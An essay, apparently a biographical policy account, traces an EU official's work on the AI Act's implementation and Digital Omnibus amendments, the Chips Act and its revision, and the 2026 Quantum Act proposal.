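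In May 2025 the Commission advertised for a team leader in Gross's unit. It asked for a law degree and at least five years' experience in each of several fields, including EU product safety law, and considered a doctorate highly desirable. It offered a contract of one to three years, which could be extended once by up to two years. The usual starting grade was AD5, the lowest for administrators, and AD8 was possible only in "very exceptional circumstances". Somebody with that experience could earn far more by advising companies on the AI Act.

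Britain's AI Security Institute had about 250 staff in August 2025, roughly 90 of them technical. It started with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office, and it can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. The comparison is even less favorable to the AI Office because it has a law to enforce and the Institute does not. Axel Voss, the German MEP who had debated the proposal with Gross in 2021, wanted at least 200 people in the AI Office's compliance and safety units alone.

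Gross had some responsibility for the shortage, since his unit and Sioli coordinated the Office's staff and budget. But he could not change the Commission's pay scales or nationality rules. The shortage probably also explains part of the delay with the guidelines.

### Gross's public statements in May 2025

By spring 2025 the Commission was reviewing many EU laws to reduce the burden on companies. Asked at POLITICO's AI and Tech Summit on 13 May whether the review could include the AI Act, Gross said the first priority was to make the Act easier to implement while keeping it effective. If that was not enough, he said, the Commission would "reflect whether we need targeted changes". AzVision's *EU Commission opens door for 'targeted changes' to AI Act* (2025), a repost of POLITICO's report, gives the fullest account.

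Gross said that "for the time being" the Commission did not really envisage reopening the Act fundamentally, which left his superiors free to change their minds. POLITICO reported this more strongly, saying he had ruled out fundamental reform.

He also said that the overdue code of practice would arrive within weeks and well before August. It arrived eight weeks later, before August but somewhat later than he had suggested. POLITICO linked the delay to heavy lobbying by the American government.

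On 21 May a reporter asked him whether the AI Act could become an international model, as the GDPR had. *AI Act still a compelling role model for regulation* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that he called it a "pretty compelling" example but conceded that other jurisdictions might take time to follow. He accepted that they had different priorities and appetites for risk, but said that the EU had remained consistent amid political volatility.

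The claim about consistency was awkward because he had raised the possibility of amendments eight days earlier. Five days later, Table.Media's *Commission on the AI Act* (2025) reported, without naming a speaker, that the Commission was saying all options were open. The political climate was also against him. The American vice-president, JD Vance, had attacked European AI regulation in February, and Britain was in no hurry to legislate. Other countries may still copy parts of the Act, such as its risk categories.

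### The Digital Omnibus on AI

In early November 2025, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Fortune (2025) that the Commission had not formally decided whether to delay parts of the Act. Days later Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, announced "targeted amendments" (Kroet, 2025, *EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty*). The College of Commissioners adopted the proposal to amend the Act on 19 November, six days before the Commission announced Gross's appointment as director.

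The main change concerned timing. The high-risk rules had been due on 2 August 2026 for systems such as recruitment tools and a year later for AI built into regulated products. The Commission proposed to start them only once standards or other support tools were available, with a final date in case these never came. It also wanted to

- extend the lighter paperwork for small companies to somewhat larger ones;
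- replace companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI with a duty on governments and the Commission to promote such knowledge;
- let developers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias;
- give the AI Office supervision of many AI systems built on GPAI models or embedded in very large platforms.

The Commission estimated savings of roughly €300 million to €430 million. It did not carry out an impact assessment because it considered the amendments "technical in nature". Some were, but a long delay is a substantive change for job applicants, who have to wait for the protection promised in the Act. The new supervisory tasks required 53 full-time posts. The Commission could fill only 15 of these by moving existing staff, and the AI Office already had posts it could not fill.

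Parliament and Council reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026 to replace the flexible start with fixed dates: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The CV-screening company therefore gets sixteen extra months and knows the date in advance, whether or not the standards are ready. After a scandal involving the chatbot Grok, they also agreed to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

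Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*), and the Council followed on 29 June. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would otherwise have started to apply.

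The result fits what Gross had said in May 2025 fairly well. The legislators kept the risk categories and the substantive requirements for high-risk systems, so they did not fundamentally reopen the Act. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Omnibus for this. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only bought time.

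Gross was less accurate about the sequence. He had said the Commission would first simplify implementation and then consider amendments if necessary. The Commission proposed the amendments while most of the high-risk guidelines were still unwritten, so it never found out whether better guidance would have been enough. It had little time to test this, because there were no standards and the deadline was approaching.

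His influence on the Omnibus proposal is unknown. Unit A/2 was the obvious place to draft it, and he was still deputy director of the Office. But EBRAINS credits him with starting the Act's implementation and does not mention the Omnibus. The phrase "targeted changes" was probably the Commission's agreed wording.

It is also unclear who succeeded him in the AI Office. In December 2025 Bertuzzi reported that a recent departure, probably Gross's, would lead to further changes in the Office's leadership. The Commission's powers to enforce the GPAI rules began on 2 August 2026, more than eight months after it had announced Gross's new post. Since then the Office has been able to demand documents and access to models, carry out evaluations, and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation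 unit has 36 people, while Agence Europe had reported a month earlier that about 40 people worked on AI safety. By October the Commission faced criticism that enforcement was too slow and had too few resources, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

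## The Chips Act and his post as a technology director

During the negotiations on the AI Act, Gross also led the legal team for the European Chips Act. Ursula von der Leyen announced the Chips Act in September 2021, when a worldwide shortage of semiconductors was holding up production at European carmakers. The Commission adopted its proposal less than five months later, on 8 February 2022, without an impact assessment. The regulation entered into force in September 2023. Its main aim was to double Europe's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030.

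The first part of the Act is a funding programme, the Chips for Europe Initiative. It puts about €3.3 billion from the EU budget, which member states are supposed to match, mainly into pilot lines, where companies and research institutes test new manufacturing processes before anyone builds factories for them. The programme also supports a shared platform for designing chips, advice centres in the member states, and work on quantum chips.

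The second part concerns new factories. A company can apply for a special status if its plant is "first-of-a-kind", meaning nothing comparable exists in the EU yet. National authorities must then process its permits quickly. In return, the company promises to keep investing in new generations of chips and to accept certain orders in an emergency.

The third part deals with shortages. The Commission and the member states monitor the supply chain together, and in a severe shortage the Council can declare a crisis. The Commission may then demand information from chip companies, buy chips on behalf of several countries, and order some factories to serve critical customers first.

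### What the lawyers had to solve

Most of the public money for factories was to come from national governments, so the Act depended heavily on state aid law, the field in which Gross had litigated for years. None of the Commission's existing guidelines suited subsidies of several billion euros to a single chip plant, so the Commission announced in 2022 that it would assess such subsidies directly under the EU treaty, which allows aid that develops an economic activity without distorting trade too much.

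The main test is the funding gap. If a factory costs €10 billion and its expected future profits are worth €7 billion today, no investor would build it, and the gap is €3 billion. The Commission said that a government could cover all of a proven gap, but no more. The first-of-a-kind condition helps justify the aid, because a subsidised plant does less harm to competitors if nobody in Europe makes the same thing. Aid for a plant with the special status still needs approval, and the Commission's competition department examines each case. In August 2024 the Commission approved €5 billion of German aid for a factory that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC is building with three European partners in Dresden, the capital of Saxony. Gross had earlier faced Saxony in court over much smaller grants.

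The drafters also had to find a legal basis for the Chips Act. The treaty's article on industrial policy lets the EU support companies but rules out harmonising national laws, so it could justify the funding programme but hardly the rules on permits and crisis orders. The Chips Act bases those rules on the internal market article, as the AI Act does, and the Commission had to argue that shortages and separate national responses to them would disrupt trade within the EU.

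Crisis orders also raise a contract law problem. A factory that has to supply a medical device maker first may deliver late to a carmaker that ordered months earlier. The Act protects the factory from liability for the delay. It also limits these orders to plants with the special status and to companies that accepted the possibility when they took public money. This makes the power easier to defend in court but less useful in a shortage, since most of the world's chip production is outside Europe, where it does not apply.

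### How much of the Chips Act was his

Later descriptions give Gross and his team a larger role. The European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile*, written while he was head of the AI unit, credits his legal team only with preparing the AI Act proposal. ZEW's CV from 2024 adds that the team supported the negotiations. EBRAINS later wrote that the team "prepared and negotiated" the proposal, and by November 2025 the European Commission was crediting Gross himself with "a central role in the negotiation and rollout" of both the AI Act and the Chips Act.

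The profiles differ partly because the oldest one seems to predate the end of the negotiations. But the change from "supporting" to "negotiating" describes the same events in different words. The credit Gross receives for the rollout is the hardest to explain, because he was running the AI unit throughout the Chips Act's first two years.

Gross was almost certainly responsible for the legal side of the proposal. His experience with subsidies was probably one reason he was chosen, and he may well have worked on the factory rules and how they fit with state aid law. The 20% target and the size of the budget were political decisions. He is unlikely to have written the technical parts, since DG CNECT had its own chip specialists for those.

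### Director for Enabling and Emerging Technologies

The European Commission announced his promotion in November 2025 without setting a starting date. EBRAINS already listed him as director for its 2025 summit, so he may have started before the end of the year, although organisers sometimes use a new title early.

Gross's predecessor appears to have been Gustav Kalbe, who had been acting director since May 2022, according to SEMICON Europa's *Gustav Kalbe*. Kalbe has a doctorate in physics and worked on optical networks at the Belgian telephone company before he joined the Commission. Gross had no comparable technical background, but a director mostly manages units, budgets and legislation, and two of the directorate's main tasks in 2026 were to prepare new laws.

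Directorate C has separate units for supercomputing, quantum technologies, and "Emerging & Disruptive Technologies", among others. According to Wikipedia's *Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology*, the directorate's mission is to help Europe develop, build and use advanced chips, photonics (technology based on light), supercomputers and quantum devices. It also prepares digital networks for the security threats that powerful computers create. Unlike unit A/2, it mainly organises public investment.

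The supercomputers belong to the EuroHPC initiative. Few European countries can afford a leading machine alone, so the EU and the participating states pool their money in a joint undertaking, a legal body with its own staff and governing board. It buys computers, places them at research centres across Europe and shares out the computing time. Its JUPITER machine in Germany was the first in Europe to reach a billion billion calculations per second. Gross oversees the initiative for the Commission, so he can influence its direction but does not run the machines.

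His post still involves some AI work, as Directorate C also supports the AI Factories, centres built around EuroHPC computers where start-ups and researchers can train models. A small company with a CV-screening tool could apply for computing time there.

### Chips Act 2.0

By the time Gross became director, the first Chips Act was clearly going to miss its main target of a 20% share for Europe. SEMI, a trade association for chip manufacturers and their suppliers, credited the act with the Dresden factory but said Europe was still far from 20%. In 2024 the Commission itself had forecast a share of 11.7% in 2030. Intel had also dropped its plan for a much larger factory in Magdeburg, although the German government had offered it nearly €10 billion.

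Industry wanted a broader approach. In April 2026, SEMI's European branch published six recommendations for revising the Chips Act, as Silicon Saxony reported in *SEMI Europe highlights six key policy recommendations* (2026). SEMI Europe called the first Act a significant milestone and urged policymakers to address the remaining structural problems.

The Commission presented its proposal for a Chips Act 2.0 on 3 June 2026, and officials explained it to the industry at a forum in Brussels the same day, according to SEMI (2026). The most important change is a stronger focus on demand. The first Act mainly helped companies build and develop things, which does little for a factory if its potential customers keep buying from Asia. At a meeting in Helsinki on 4 December, Virkkunen asked companies to announce early which chips they will need and to invest alongside the public sector, the European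 Commission reported the same day.

Early announcements would help manufacturers to plan, but a carmaker can say that it will need a certain chip in 2030 and still choose the cheapest supplier when the time comes. The new approach will therefore work only if buyers have a reason to prefer European chips, such as public money, security requirements or fear of another shortage.

The more than 20 companies and research organisations in Helsinki described the gaps they still saw in the European supply chain, and the Commission said it would use their comments in the negotiations. Parliament and Council had not yet agreed on the law, and Virkkunen urged them to do so quickly. Representatives of Lithuania, which takes over the Council presidency in January 2027, also attended.

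The European Commission used the occasion to list the first Act's achievements: pilot lines, competence centres, trial production of quantum chips and, recently, the design platform. All of these come from the Act's funding programme. They may matter a good deal in the long run, but they add little to Europe's production by 2030.

### The Quantum Act

Quantum computers use the behaviour of matter at very small scales to solve some problems much faster than ordinary computers. Related techniques allow extremely precise sensors, which can be used to navigate without satellites, and new ways to protect communications. Europe is strong in the research, but its start-ups often struggle to fund their growth and depend on foreign components. The Quantum Europe Strategy of July 2025 aimed to change this. Its five areas were research, infrastructure, the wider industry, space and dual-use (civilian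 and military) technology, and skills, according to The Brussels Times' *EU stakes claim as quantum tech race heats up globally* (2026).

Gross took over the planned EU Quantum Act at an early stage and had to turn an existing plan into a finished document, as he had with the White Paper on AI in 2020. The European Commission opened a consultation on 31 October 2025, 25 days before his appointment, and closed it on 15 December. Its *Commission invites contributions to shape future EU Quantum Act* (2025) listed three objectives: more research and innovation, more industrial capacity, and safer supply chains. The quantum unit in Directorate C was in charge of the file, according to the Commission's *Call for Evidence for an Impact Assessment*.

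The most detailed account of the preparation comes from a meeting of IGLO, a network of research liaison offices in Brussels, on 26 May 2026. According to the meeting notes in *IGLO Digital Working Group* (Čechmanová, 2026), the new law would resemble the second Chips Act more than the AI Act. The new law was meant to coordinate and promote an industry and place few obligations on its companies.

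Several later disputes also came up in the discussion that day. Countries with their own quantum plans, such as Germany, could not make a "180-degree turn" to suit a new European programme. Full independence from foreign technology seemed unrealistic, and trying to protect everything could slow innovation. Start-ups also needed money to grow, which better coordination alone would not provide.

The Commission had hoped to publish the Quantum Act proposal by the end of the summer. Tar (2026) reported in *EU Quantum Act could arrive this year to support industry scale-up* that on 3 September Thomas Skordas, a deputy director-general of DG CNECT and thus senior to Gross, still thought it might slip into 2027. "The act is not about budget," Skordas told an audience at the European Parliament, according to The Next Web's *EU official calls for consolidation among Europe’s quantum startups* (2026).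 He saw its purpose as bringing people together and pointing them in the right direction.

The Commission presented the proposal on 25 November 2026. Its Quantum Europe Framework Initiative would link EU and national programmes around shared priorities, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Quantum Act to target encryption, supply chains, and new investment push* (2026). The Act is also meant to prepare digital systems for post-quantum cryptography, encryption that a future quantum computer could not break.

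The proposal's most contentious provision would bar companies under non-EU control from public quantum contracts (Stanciuc, 2026, *What the EU Quantum Act changes for quantum companies?*). Since the test is control, it would presumably also exclude the European subsidiaries of American companies. This would give European start-ups customers they might otherwise lose to larger rivals, but a university or hospital that wants the best available machine may have to settle for a weaker one.

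The €50 billion in Euronews' *EU unveils €50 billion quantum industry investment plans* (2026) refers to a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, which the Commission announced together with the Act. The fund would buy shares in companies working on strategic technologies, including AI, so quantum companies would get only part of it. The Commission, the European Investment Bank and member states would back the fund to attract private investors, whose money is probably included in the total. Funding for quantum research has to wait for the next EU budget. Skordas's description therefore still fits the Act itself, while the fund is the Commission's response to the complaint about growth capital.

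Researchers and companies gave their first public reactions at a conference in Dublin on 30 November. Virkkunen told them that the sector should be worth more than €150 billion worldwide by 2040 and that no company should have to leave Europe for lack of finance. *Quantum leaders back EU’s Quantum Act but flag gaps at Dublin conference* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the audience as relieved but worried. Lene Oddershede of the Novo Nordisk Foundation pointed out that several materials needed for quantum devices are not made in Europe, and called the EU's borders "a bit too tight" for the partners and chips it still depends on. Cécile Perrault of the industry group QuIC called the proposal "great" but objected to restrictions on critical components.

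Their objection is hard to dismiss, because the restrictions would take effect sooner than European suppliers could replace the missing parts. A start-up that cannot import a special laser or cooling system has no product to sell, even if public buyers favour it. The proposal is only at the start of the legislative process, so Parliament and Council can still soften the restrictions or phase them in.
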